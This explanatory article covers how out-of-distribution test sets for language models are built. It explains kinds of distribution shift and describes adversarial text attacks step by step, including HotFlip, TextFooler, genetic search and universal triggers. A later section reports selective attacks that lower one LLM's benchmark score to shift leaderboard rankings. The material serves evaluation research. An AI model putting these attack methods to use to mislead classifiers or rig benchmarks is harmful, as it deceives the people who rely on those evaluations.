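# How out-of-distribution test sets for language models are built: adversarial perturbation, domain shift and dataset artefacts

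## What is an out-of-distribution test set?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set is a set of labelled examples drawn from a different distribution than a model's training data. Researchers build such sets because a high score on text resembling the training data has proved a poor guide to how a language model handles other text. Scores on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 within a year, according to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022). Over the same years, researchers repeatedly found that high-scoring models failed on text that differed from their training data in genre, in population or in some regularity the models had relied on.

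Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. For example, the premise "A woman in a red coat is feeding the pigeons" entails the hypothesis "A woman is feeding the pigeons". Suppose a model trained on thousands of such pairs, all about photographs, labels this one correctly. There are three common ways to turn this pair into an OOD test.

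A tester can create an adversarial perturbation by editing the words until the model answers incorrectly. The tester changes "red" to "scarlet", then "woman" to "lady", checks the model's answer after each change, and keeps the first version the model gets wrong. The edits should preserve the meaning, so the correct label should still be entailment.

The test builder can also replace the original pair with one from another genre, such as a government report. The premise might be "The committee deferred its January vote on the tariff until March", and the hypothesis "The committee did not vote on the tariff in January". The task and label stay the same, but the vocabulary and style change.

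The tester can also target a shortcut. Suppose that hypotheses in the training data that reuse the words of their premises are nearly always entailed, so a model can do well by counting shared words. The tester rewrites the hypothesis as "The pigeons are feeding a woman". Nearly every word still occurs in the premise, but the premise no longer entails the hypothesis. Word overlap is a dataset artefact here because it predicts the label as a result of how people made the dataset, not because of what entailment is.

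### Distributions and the processes behind them

A distribution assigns a probability to every possible example. In a classification task, an example has an input x (here the two sentences) and a label y (here entailment, contradiction or neutral), so the relevant distribution is the joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of text and label. Nobody can write this down for English sentences. In practice, the data-generating process determines it, which includes where the premises came from, what instructions the hypothesis writers got, which examples were discarded and who assigned the labels. A change in any of these can change P(x, y).

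In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call a problem out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training and test data have different joint distributions P(x, y), and an ordinary learning problem otherwise. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) had earlier proposed the term "dataset shift" for the same condition in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, after listing six other names for it.

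A random split of one dataset cannot test for this, because the training and test examples come from the same pool and therefore follow the same P(x, y). A good score on the test part shows that the model handles more of the same text, but not how it handles text from another process. To build an OOD test, the tester must choose how the test data will differ from the training data. No model can generalise to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to its training data, as Yu and colleagues note, so every OOD test depends on a judgement about which differences a model should be able to handle.

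An OOD test set is not harder by definition. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), a version of RoBERTa (a language model from 2019) trained on SNLI, an NLI dataset about image captions, scored 90.1% on SNLI and 77.9% on MultiNLI, which covers ten genres. But a version trained on RTE, a much smaller dataset with only two labels, scored 75.1% on RTE and 82.0% on SNLI, with SNLI's labels merged into two. These models are old and their scores are only of historical interest, but the second result is still a reason not to define OOD by worse performance. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023) define it that way in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification*, where they call a model OOD if it performs significantly worse on the new distribution.

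Besides NLI, three tasks recur in this literature. Sentiment analysis is deciding whether a text, often a review, expresses a positive or negative opinion. Paraphrase identification is deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Reading comprehension is answering a question from a given passage, often by picking out the words that contain the answer.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

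The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

P(y | x) is the probability of a label given the text, and P(x | y) is the probability of a text given its label. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

In **covariate shift** (a covariate is an input variable), P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, a sentiment model trained on film reviews might be tested on book reviews. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* notes that "book" replaces "movie" in this case, while the words of praise stay roughly the same. A given review would have the same correct label in either collection.

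In **label shift**, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. The textbook *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a spam filter trained on an equal mix of spam and ordinary mail, then used where only 10% of mail is spam. The wording of spam stays the same, but its lower frequency is enough to change the best guess for ambiguous messages. If a phrase occurs in 2% of spam and 1% of other mail, a message containing it has a 0.67 probability of being spam in the balanced training data. In the real mailbox, that probability is (0.1 × 0.02) / (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.18, so the best guess changes from spam to ordinary mail.

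In **concept shift**, P(y | x) changes, so the same input has a different correct label. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. They also point out that if the input includes a word that identifies the product, the two cases are no longer the same input, and the concept shift becomes a covariate shift. So the kind of shift depends partly on how much context the tester counts as part of x.

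Researchers use the names for these shifts inconsistently. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for the mascara case, which most others call concept shift. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, found a change in label proportions called "prior probability shift", "target shift", "class-prior change" and "global drift", among other names. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found a paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(y | x), which the usual definition holds fixed. Checking which probability an author holds fixed is safer than relying on the name.

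Moreno-Torres and colleagues also tie the definitions to the direction of causation. On their account, covariate shift arises only where the input determines the label, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift only where the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. Text datasets can be of either kind. When an annotator reads an existing review and marks it positive, the text comes before the label. Much of the best-known NLI data was made in the opposite order, by giving people a premise and asking them, for example, to write a sentence that contradicts it, so the label could affect their wording.

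A deeper difficulty is that checking whether P(y | x) is the same in two datasets requires comparing labels at the same x. This is harder for text than for most data, because two text collections seldom contain the same sentence. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, observe that in language work the two sides may not even share a vocabulary. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) shows that the usual measures of a change in P(y | x) are ill-defined when training and test inputs do not overlap, and replaces them with a comparison between pairs of inputs, one from each side. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) chooses the pairs by optimal transport, a method that moves one distribution onto another with the least total movement and so matches each input with near counterparts.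 People who build text test sets rarely make such comparisons. When they claim that the labels have not shifted, they usually mean that a competent reader would give each text the same label whichever collection it appeared in. This is reasonable, but it is a judgement about readers rather than a measurement on the data.

### One scheme for the three families

Adversarial perturbation, domain shift and dataset artefacts developed as separate lines of research. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) treat all three as covariate shift. This fits domains naturally, since news and fiction come from different data-generating processes. It also fits artefacts if data with the artefact and data without it count as two domains. Adversarial examples fit less easily, because researchers first thought of an attack as a worst-case test of small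 changes to one input. Li and colleagues regard the attacked texts as a sample from a new distribution that lies around the original one and whose shape depends on the attack method. The shape also depends on the model under attack, since the search stops where that model errs, so the same attack produces different test distributions for different models.

The scheme then sorts the features of a text by their relation to the label. A feature is task-relevant if its distribution differs from label to label, and task-irrelevant if it does not. This gives three kinds:

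- **Semantic features** are relevant in the true distribution of the task. In the pigeon example, who feeds whom is one.
- **Background features** are irrelevant in the true distribution. That the sentence describes a photograph is one, and so are style and genre.
- **Biased features** are irrelevant in the true distribution but predict the label in the training data. Word overlap was one in the example above.

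The first two terms come from *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, which mostly uses "semantic shift" to mean that the test data contains classes the model never saw in training. But Li and colleagues count even a misspelling that turns an informative word into an unknown one as a semantic shift.

They write the training distribution of inputs as a sum over labels, where g(x) stands for the features that generalise and b(x) for the biased ones:

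P₀(x) = Σ_y P₀(g(x) | y) P₀(b(x) | y) P₀(y)

The formula assumes that the two kinds of feature are independent given the label. A test set aimed at an artefact breaks the link between b(x) and y and changes as little else as possible. This is still covariate shift for the whole text, provided the text determines the label, but not for the biased feature alone. Suppose 90% of high-overlap pairs in training are entailments, but only 50% are in the test set. No pair's correct label has changed, but P(entailment | high overlap) has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5, which is a concept shift for a model that uses only overlap. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) examines the general question of whether covariate shift still holds when part of the input is discarded. This explains how a shift that wouldn't affect a perfect reader's accuracy can severely reduce that of a model that relies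 on shortcuts.

All three families change more than one kind of feature. According to Li and colleagues, attacks that use the model's internal gradients tend to change biased features, while paraphrase attacks change background features such as style. New domains usually change both background and semantic features. Sets that remove an artefact also introduce other changes. For example, HANS is an NLI set from 2019 in which hypotheses reuse the premise's words without following from it, but its sentences come from syntactic templates and differ in style from what people write. It is therefore impossible to tell from the score alone whether a model failed on HANS because it relied on word overlap or partly because the sentences are odd.

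Li and colleagues say that covariate shift keeps both P(y | x) and P(y) fixed, but the standard definition, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues give, fixes only P(y | x). The extra condition is hard to meet because P(y) is the average of P(y | x) over all inputs, and that average usually changes when the inputs do. For example, book reviewers may be kinder than film reviewers, which would make positive labels more common in book reviews. González and colleagues call covariate shift "pure" if the label proportions stay the same and "mixed" if they change.

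Li and colleagues concede that some constructions break their two conditions. PAWS, a paraphrase set from 2019, contains pairs with nearly the same words in a different order, and its makers balanced the labels among high-overlap pairs so that word overlap would not predict the label. That can change P(y), which the standard definition allows. It is more serious when an attack changes the correct label but the test set keeps the old one, because the answer key is then wrong. Even a very small edit can change the label. In an example from Yang and colleagues, "I thank my mother, Anna, Smith and John" thanks four people, but without the first comma Anna is the mother and the sentence thanks only three. Wang and colleagues stress that editing a text to change its label is also legitimate, as long as the tester records the new label.

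### Where the shift comes from

Hupkes and colleagues drew up the GenBench taxonomy, which classifies generalisation tests along five dimensions, and applied it to 619 experiments from 449 papers. The source of the shift is the most important dimension for building a test set, because it determines how much the tester controls. Formally, every example has some property τ, such as its length, its date or how fast a model learned it, and a rule based on τ splits the examples into training and test sets.

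| Source of the shift | What the tester controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally occurring | Neither the texts nor the dividing rule | Train on image captions, test on fiction |
| Partitioned natural corpus | The dividing rule | Hold back the longest sentences of one corpus for the test |
| Generated shift | The texts on one side, usually the test side | HANS; texts edited by an attack |
| Fully generated | The texts on both sides and the rule | SCAN, an artificial language of commands |

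Cross-domain tests mostly belong in the first row, but they belong in the second when the tester chooses how to split a single corpus. Adversarial perturbation belongs in the third, as do most sets that target an artefact, because somebody writes or rewrites the test items. Sets made by filtering are harder to place, because an algorithm discards the examples that are easy for a simple model and nobody writes anything new. If the filter runs on an existing dataset, the result is closer to a partition, with τ as the ease of the example. The fourth row lies largely outside the three families.

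Hupkes and colleagues also use the label "assumed shift" for studies that claim to test generalisation without checking that training and test data differ. Some researchers had the training data but did not check it, while others had no access to it, as with many of the models tested on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from 2022. A test set is out of distribution (OOD) only relative to some training set, so calling it OOD is a guess when the training set is secret.

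## How does an adversarial attack generate a test example?

An adversarial attack starts from a text that a model labels correctly and searches for an edited version that the model gets wrong. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a software library of 16 published attacks and divides each into four parts. The goal is the failure the attacker wants: any wrong label, one particular wrong label, or, for a translation system, an output that shares no words with the original translation. The transformation produces candidate edits, such as replacing a word with a near-synonym. The constraints rule out candidates that change the text too much. The search method determines which candidates the attacker tries and in what order.

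Published attacks often share parts, as these five do. All of them can aim at any wrong label.

| Attack | Transformation | Main constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip (word version) | Word swaps ranked by gradient | Word similarity, part of speech, number of words changed | Beam search |
| TextFooler | Near-synonyms | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, most important words first |
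| Genetic attack | Near-synonyms | Word similarity, fluency, share of words changed | Genetic algorithm |
| BAE | Words that a language model predicts for the gap | Sentence similarity | Greedy, most important words first |
| DeepWordBug | Inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing characters | Number of character edits | Greedy, most important words first |

The search matters because there are too many combinations to try them all. If each word of a 20-word sentence can either stay or be replaced by one of 50 substitutes, there are 51²⁰ versions, or about 10³⁴.

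### What the attacker sees and edits

Li and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the model's error. A grey-box attacker sees only the probability the model gives each label, and a black-box attacker sees only the final prediction. Many researchers also use "black-box" when the attacker can see the probabilities.

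An attacker can edit a character, a word or a whole sentence. In a news item about Soweto's 100th birthday, changing one character, from "mood" to "mooP", switched a classifier's prediction from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95%. An attacker can also leave the text as it is and add the same phrase to every input.

### HotFlip: estimating the effect of a swap

The Soweto example comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which adapts an idea from attacks on images to text. In those attacks, an attacker uses the gradient to shift every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error. An attacker can't shift a word slightly, because there is nothing between "good" and "fine", so HotFlip instead uses the gradient to predict which swap would increase the error most.

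A model represents each word w by a vector e_w, its embedding. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label, and let ∇L be its gradient with respect to e_w. Replacing w with s changes the loss by approximately

ΔL ≈ (e_s − e_w) · ∇L

Suppose e_w = (1, 0) and ∇L = (−0.5, 0.8). For a candidate with embedding (0.8, 0.9), the difference e_s − e_w is (−0.2, 0.9), so the estimated change in loss is (−0.2)(−0.5) + (0.9)(0.8) = +0.82. For a candidate at (1.2, −0.3), the difference is (0.2, −0.3) and the estimate is −0.34. The attacker picks the first candidate because the second would probably make the model more confident in the right answer.

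The term e_w · ∇L is the same for every candidate at one position, so Li and colleagues leave it out of their version of the formula, but an attacker choosing between positions has to keep it. They also look for the smallest value rather than the largest, because their adversarial loss falls as the attack gets closer to its goal.

Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the estimate for characters. *OutFlip* (2021) gives it for whole words and requires the two words to be similar and have the same part of speech. Both are first-order estimates, which treat the loss as a straight line through the current point. They can be badly wrong for a word far from the original, so the attacker still has to run the model on the edited text.

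This method is fast because one forward pass and one backward pass through the model are enough to rank every possible swap at every position, whereas measuring the effects exactly would take a separate run for each swap. To make several edits in a row, Ebrahimi and colleagues use beam search, which keeps the best few partly edited texts, recomputes the gradient for each, and extends them by one more edit. With a beam of ten and edits limited to 10% of the characters, they made a news classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the texts.

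The word version was much less productive. It required the two words to have the same part of speech and a cosine similarity above 0.8 between their vectors (1 means that they point in the same direction), and it did not replace stop words such as "the". Under these constraints, it produced only 41 examples with one or two swaps, from 2% of the film-review sentences that the model had classified correctly.

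### Universal triggers

A universal trigger is a phrase that causes errors on many different inputs. The attacker uses the same kind of gradient estimate but averages it over a batch of texts to find words that cause errors across the whole batch. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), Wallace and colleagues found such triggers in 2019 with full access to one model and then reused them on others. The triggers pushed sentiment classifiers towards a chosen label and made reading-comprehension models give an answer the attacker had picked in advance.

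Most triggers are nonsense, and the method assumes that adding nonsense leaves the correct label unchanged. Li and colleagues also describe a generator that produces fluent phrases, such as "natural energy efficiency", though these may not fit the surrounding text.

### TextFooler: deleting words to find the important ones

An attacker without gradients can find the influential words by removing them. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built TextFooler on this idea. It needs only the model's output probabilities, and it works in this order:

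1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the probability of the correct label falls. This drop is the word's importance.
2. Sort the words by importance and remove stop words from the list.
3. For the most important word, collect up to 50 near neighbours in a vector space designed to place synonyms close together, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
4. Discard neighbours with a different part of speech, then those that make the sentence as a whole too dissimilar according to a sentence encoder (a model that turns a sentence into one vector).
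5. Run the model on each remaining version. If any version gets a wrong label, keep the one most similar to the original text and stop. Otherwise keep the substitute that lowers the correct label's probability most and go on to the next word.

Suppose a sentiment model gives "Perfect performance by the actor" a 0.99 probability of being positive. If the probability falls to 0.60 without "perfect" and 0.97 without "actor", the words' importance scores are 0.39 and 0.02, so the attacker starts with "perfect". If deleting a word changes the predicted label, its score also includes the rise in the new label's probability, which moves the word up the list. Morris and colleagues show a real attack on this sentence, in which replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changed the prediction from 99% positive to 100% negative.

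Jin and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, for each task and then attacked it. Its accuracy on short film reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, with 16.7% of the words changed. On SNLI it fell from 89.4% to 4.0%. Much of the drop was due to the ranking step. When they changed the same share of words at random positions, accuracy fell only to 68.3% on the reviews and 59.2% on SNLI.

The paper is unclear about what the fourth step compares each candidate with. In the prose it is the original sentence, but in the pseudocode it is the latest edited version. Comparing with the latest version is a weaker check, because each small change can pass even if together they take the text far from the original.

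### Genetic search, predictions only, and paraphrase

TextFooler never reverses a substitution, so it may miss words that would work in combination but don't look promising alone. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues searched more widely with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 60 copies of the text, each with one word replaced by a near-synonym that fits the context. A copy's fitness is the probability the model gives to the attacker's chosen wrong label. If no copy makes the model predict that label, the fittest copy passes unchanged into the next generation, and pairs of copies produce the rest, with fitter copies more likely to become parents. Each child takes each word at random from either parent and then undergoes one more substitution. The search stops at the first success or after 20 generations.

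This attack succeeded on 97% of long film reviews and 70% of NLI pairs. A greedy version, which used the same substitution step without a population, succeeded on 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words, compared with 14.7% for the full attack. Alzantot and colleagues attribute the lower NLI figure to short sentences, because a hypothesis has nine words on average and the attacker could change at most a quarter of them.

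Both attacks need the model's probabilities to tell whether an edit is helping. With predictions alone, an edit that nearly changes the prediction looks the same as one that does nothing. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an attack that needs only predictions. The attacker picks 30% of the positions at random and substitutes random synonyms until the prediction changes. The attacker then restores the original words one at a time, starting with those that bring the text closest to the original, as long as the model still errs. A genetic algorithm then improves the resulting text.

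Paraphrase generators rewrite the whole sentence. Li and colleagues list generators that translate a text into another language and back, impose a chosen sentence structure, or change the style. Another method encodes the sentence as a vector, shifts the vector slightly and decodes it into new text. The attacker then only needs to check which rewrites the model gets wrong. Paraphrasing can change word order and syntax in ways that word swaps cannot, but researchers seldom use it for attacks because paraphrases that reliably keep the meaning are hard to generate.

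### Success rate and query count

Researchers usually compute the attack success rate as the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an edit that changes the prediction. If A is the model's accuracy before the attack and A′ its accuracy afterwards, the rate is (A − A′) / A. For BERT on short film reviews, this is (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0, or 86.6%. Li and colleagues instead divide the number of successes by the size of the whole test sample, which would give 74.5% here. The gap between the two figures widens as the model's original accuracy falls.

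The query count is the number of times the attacker runs the model on one text. For TextFooler attacking BERT, it grows roughly in line with text length, from 60 queries for an SNLI hypothesis to 1,134 for a long film review. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) compared four attacks on the same 170 film reviews and the same RoBERTa model. Its query counts are averages over successful edits that human readers judged to have kept the sentiment.

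| Attack | Success rate | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 43.0% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 515 |
| Genetic attack (a faster variant) | 38.2% | 3,558 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 140,956 |

SememePSO replaces words with others that share basic units of meaning, and searches with a moving population of candidates. The same study had people swap words by hand. They succeeded on 48.8% of the reviews, with about 11 queries per success, not counting the queries used to compute the importance scores they saw on screen.

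The table does not give a fair ranking of search methods, because each attack also has its own constraints, and looser constraints make success easier. Jin and colleagues reported success rates on SNLI of 95.8% for TextFooler and 70.0% for the genetic attack, but 70% is also the figure that Alzantot and colleagues had published for the genetic attack on a different NLI model. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, gave both search methods the same constraints and found that the genetic search succeeded more often. They traced TextFooler's reported advantage to its more lenient constraints. A high success rate also does not show that the original labels are still correct for the edited texts.

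### Each model gets its own test set

The same attack produces different texts for different models, so its success rate depends on both the model and the attack procedure. In *TextAttack*, Morris and colleagues compared different attacks on the same small sentiment model. Its accuracy fell from 77.3% without an attack to 64.6% under the word version of HotFlip, 25.5% under BAE and 2.2% under TextFooler.

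A tester can save the examples found by attacking one model, then run other models on them so that all take the same test. Each model's score is its accuracy on those examples. Jin and colleagues did this with TextFooler, keeping only the examples that had fooled the attacked model.

| Examples made against | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WordLSTM (long film reviews) | BERT | 87.9% |
| BERT (long film reviews) | WordLSTM | 85.1% |
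| ESIM (SNLI) | BERT | 59.3% |
| BERT (SNLI) | ESIM | 54.6% |

WordLSTM and ESIM are older kinds of neural network. BERT labelled 90.9% of unedited long film reviews correctly. A direct attack reduced this to 13.6%, but BERT still labelled 87.9% correctly when the reviews had been edited to fool WordLSTM. Most of those edits exploited weaknesses specific to WordLSTM. The SNLI examples were better at fooling models they weren't built to fool, perhaps because changing one or two words in a very short sentence is more likely to change its meaning.

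Jin and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that examples made against BERT, the most accurate model, transfer best. They tested each of the other four models on examples from two sources, and those made against BERT were the more damaging for only one model, ESIM.

A frozen test set is the same for every model, but its examples reflect the weaknesses of the model used to make them. That model fails every example by construction, so its score can't be fairly compared with the others. Models that resemble it are also likely to do worse than models that don't.

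### Selective attacks on LLM benchmarks

An edit that fools one model does not always fool another, and a dishonest tester could exploit this. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) looked for edits that lower one large language model's score without lowering its competitors' scores. They used 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and three open models of similar size: Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The attacker could edit the question and the instruction but not the four answer options, and could see the probability the model gave each option.

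BAE and DeepWordBug were each run in two versions. The ordinary version searched for edited questions that the target model answered wrongly. The selective version also required the other models to answer the edited question correctly.

When selective BAE targeted Mistral, Mistral's accuracy fell from 59% to 46%, while Qwen's stayed at 74% and Llama's rose from 69% to 71%. When it targeted Qwen, Qwen's accuracy fell from 74% to 47% and Mistral's from 59% to 51%, so Qwen went from 15 percentage points ahead of Mistral to 4 behind. Llama's score in that run covers only college chemistry, so it is not comparable. Qwen2-7B also fell behind the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, dropping from 74% to 58% while the smaller model rose from 58% to 62%. Character edits usually reduced accuracy less.

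Some of the selectivity appeared even without the special constraint. In the ordinary runs, the target lost 6 to 14 points more than each of the other models, although according to the paper's text, the differences rarely exceeded 5 points.

In another experiment, a language model wrote five paraphrases of each question. Dubrovsky and colleagues rated each paraphrase on whether the target model failed and the other models kept their answers, then trained the paraphraser to prefer the higher-rated ones. After three rounds, the score of the target, Qwen2.5-7B, had fallen from 81% to 71%, and Llama's had fallen by 4 points. It was harder to raise a chosen model's score without affecting other models. Qwen gained 5 points, but Llama lost 16.

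The paper gives two different scores for Qwen2-7B under what appears to be the same ordinary BAE attack, 52% in one table and 69% in another. The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is on today's leading models. The selective constraint allows only edits that the comparison models still answer correctly, so their scores stay stable largely because of how the edits were selected. A better test would run the finished questions on a model that wasn't used to choose them.

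Even so, the results are a problem for leaderboards, which rank models by benchmark score. Two wordings of a question can look equally reasonable but put different models ahead, so anyone who chooses the wording after seeing the models' answers can influence the ranking, especially among models with similar scores. Dubrovsky and colleagues recommend independent audits and randomised, regularly refreshed pools of questions. Fixing the wording before any model answers would also prevent this kind of influence.

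## Do attacked texts keep their meaning and their label?

An attack succeeds when an edit changes the model's answer, but the new answer is an error only if the correct label has stayed the same. Morris and colleagues give an example in their reexamination of published attacks. TextFooler edited a sentence about a film, replacing "riveting" with "baffling" and "surprisingly romantic ride" with "surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT labelled the original positive and the edited sentence negative. This counted as an error, though many readers would also take the edited sentence to be negative.

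Attacks on images seldom change the correct label. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) explain in *Elephant in the Room* that a little noise does not make a panda look like a gibbon to a person, whereas adding the word "not" can reverse the sentiment of a sentence. If attackers were allowed to change the correct label, replacing "amazing" with "awful" could count as fooling a sentiment classifier.

An attack keeps trying edits until the model's answer changes. This makes invalid edits, those that change the correct label, more common among the successes, because a good model usually changes its answer when the correct label changes. A perfect model would change its answer only then, so every success against it would be invalid. As models improve, invalid edits should make up a larger share of the successes, unless the attack's constraints rule them out.

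### Four constraints on an edit

Morris and colleagues distinguish four constraints that an attacker may have to meet and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

- **Semantics:** the text keeps its meaning. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this constraint.
- **Grammaticality:** the edit adds no grammatical errors, such as "Shall I compares thee".
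- **Overlap:** the characters stay close to the original. Heavy misspelling, such as "5umm3r's", breaks this one.
- **Non-suspicion:** the text looks unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but a reader would suspect that somebody had changed it.

Preserving a text's meaning usually preserves its label, but Morris and colleagues point out an exception. If the task is to tell modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer. More often, the label stays the same when the meaning changes. Replacing "riveting" with "charming" in a film review changes the meaning, but the review is still positive. A test set's answer key remains correct as long as the labels are preserved, but a claim that a model fails on equivalent text also requires the meaning to be preserved.

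### What readers make of the edits

Several earlier studies had asked people how similar the original and edited texts were. Morris and colleagues thought this question too lenient, because two sentences can share most of their words and still mean different things. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"), and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of the genetic attack's increased the number of errors in the text. When judges saw a mix of real and edited film-review sentences, they distinguished them with 69.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

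Readers' judgements of the label can be much more favourable. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, a separate group rated the sentiment of the edited film reviews, with three or four raters for most texts. The last column below is the product of the other two: the share of all reviews for which the attack changed the model's answer and kept the sentiment.

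| Source of the edits | Success rate | Sentiment kept, among successes | Success with sentiment kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| Genetic attack (a faster variant) | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |

The people who wrote edits were told to preserve meaning and grammar, yet they did worst at keeping the sentiment. Without those instructions, they had fooled the model on 86% of reviews. Their edits contained fewer grammatical errors than those of most attacks, but ratings of naturalness mostly did not differ significantly between human and machine edits. Having to swap single words may therefore partly explain the unnatural wording in both.

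TextFooler kept the sentiment of 93% of these reviews, but raters in Morris and colleagues' study gave its edits to reviews from the same collection only 3.41 for preserving meaning. These results are compatible because a long review usually expresses its opinion several times, so a few bad substitutions can distort its meaning without changing whether it is favourable.

Shorter texts have less of this redundancy. Xu and colleagues collected sentiment ratings for restaurant reviews of up to 50 words and punctuation marks, using 50 successful edits per attack. Raters saw the original sentiment in 69% of the reviews edited by TextFooler, 57% of those edited by the word version of HotFlip, and 33% of those edited by TYC, another gradient-based attack. They recognised the recorded sentiment in only 86% of unedited reviews, so some of the mismatches come from the raters or the original labels.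 Xu and colleagues still concluded from the lower rates for edited reviews that the attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment.

Xu and colleagues also found that automatic checks can miss bad edits. A BERT model trained to classify sentences as acceptable or unacceptable English gave very high acceptability scores to some jumbled strings of words. HotFlip's edits scored well on word overlap with the originals, but people judged most of them poor paraphrases.

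### Stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its constraints until people agreed that the edits preserved meaning. Their version, TFAdjusted, requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between the original and edited sentences. It also rejects any edit that adds errors found by a grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset.

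| Dataset | Meaning rating, before → after | Success rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

Judges' accuracy at spotting the edits also fell, from 69.2% to 58.8%. The word-similarity threshold caused most of the fall in attack success. When Morris and colleagues removed only that threshold, success rose again to between 53% and 87%, but removing only the grammar checker raised it by less than two points.

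The share of texts for which a valid synonym attack exists probably lies between the two success rates. A threshold on word similarity can reject good synonyms along with bad ones, so TFAdjusted may miss valid edits that would fool the model. The figures therefore do not mean that some 80% of TextFooler's successes were invalid. An average rating of 4 also does not guarantee that every remaining edit is valid. The share is not zero, because TFAdjusted made BERT classify a negative sentence about a film as positive just by changing "film" to "films".

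### How AdvGLUE filtered its examples

Instead of relying on thresholds alone, test builders can ask people to label the edited texts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, did this for AdvGLUE, a benchmark that covers five tasks from GLUE. For its word-level edits, they ran five attacks against three models: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. An edit that fooled the model under attack then had to pass four filters:

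1. It also had to fool the other two models.
2. It could change at most 15% of the words.
3. At least four of five trained annotators had to choose the same label for the edited text.
4. The majority's label had to match the original one.

The filters removed around nine in ten edits. The table shows the share of all successful edits that each filter removed, averaged over the five attacks.

| Task | Poor transfer | Heavy editing | Annotators disagreed | Label changed | Total |
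|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 61.5% | 16.0% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 89.6% |
| MultiNLI (inference) | 41.4% | 39.4% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 94.4% |
| RTE (inference) | 56.0% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 90.5% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 63.6% | 18.6% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 94.6% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 50.7% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 95.1% |

The paper's abstract counts all of these removals together when it states that around 90% of the edits either changed the meaning or misled annotators. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) repeats the claim. But the two automatic filters removed 77% to 85% of all edits, while annotators' judgements removed only 10% to 14%. The filters removed edits that fooled BERT but not RoBERTa, which may be valid and which no annotator looked at.

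That smaller figure understates the problem, because the annotators saw only the edits that had passed the automatic filters. They rejected 53% to 71% of these, depending on the task. For roughly 18% to 31% of the edits they saw, a clear majority chose a different label. The other rejections were for disagreement among the annotators.

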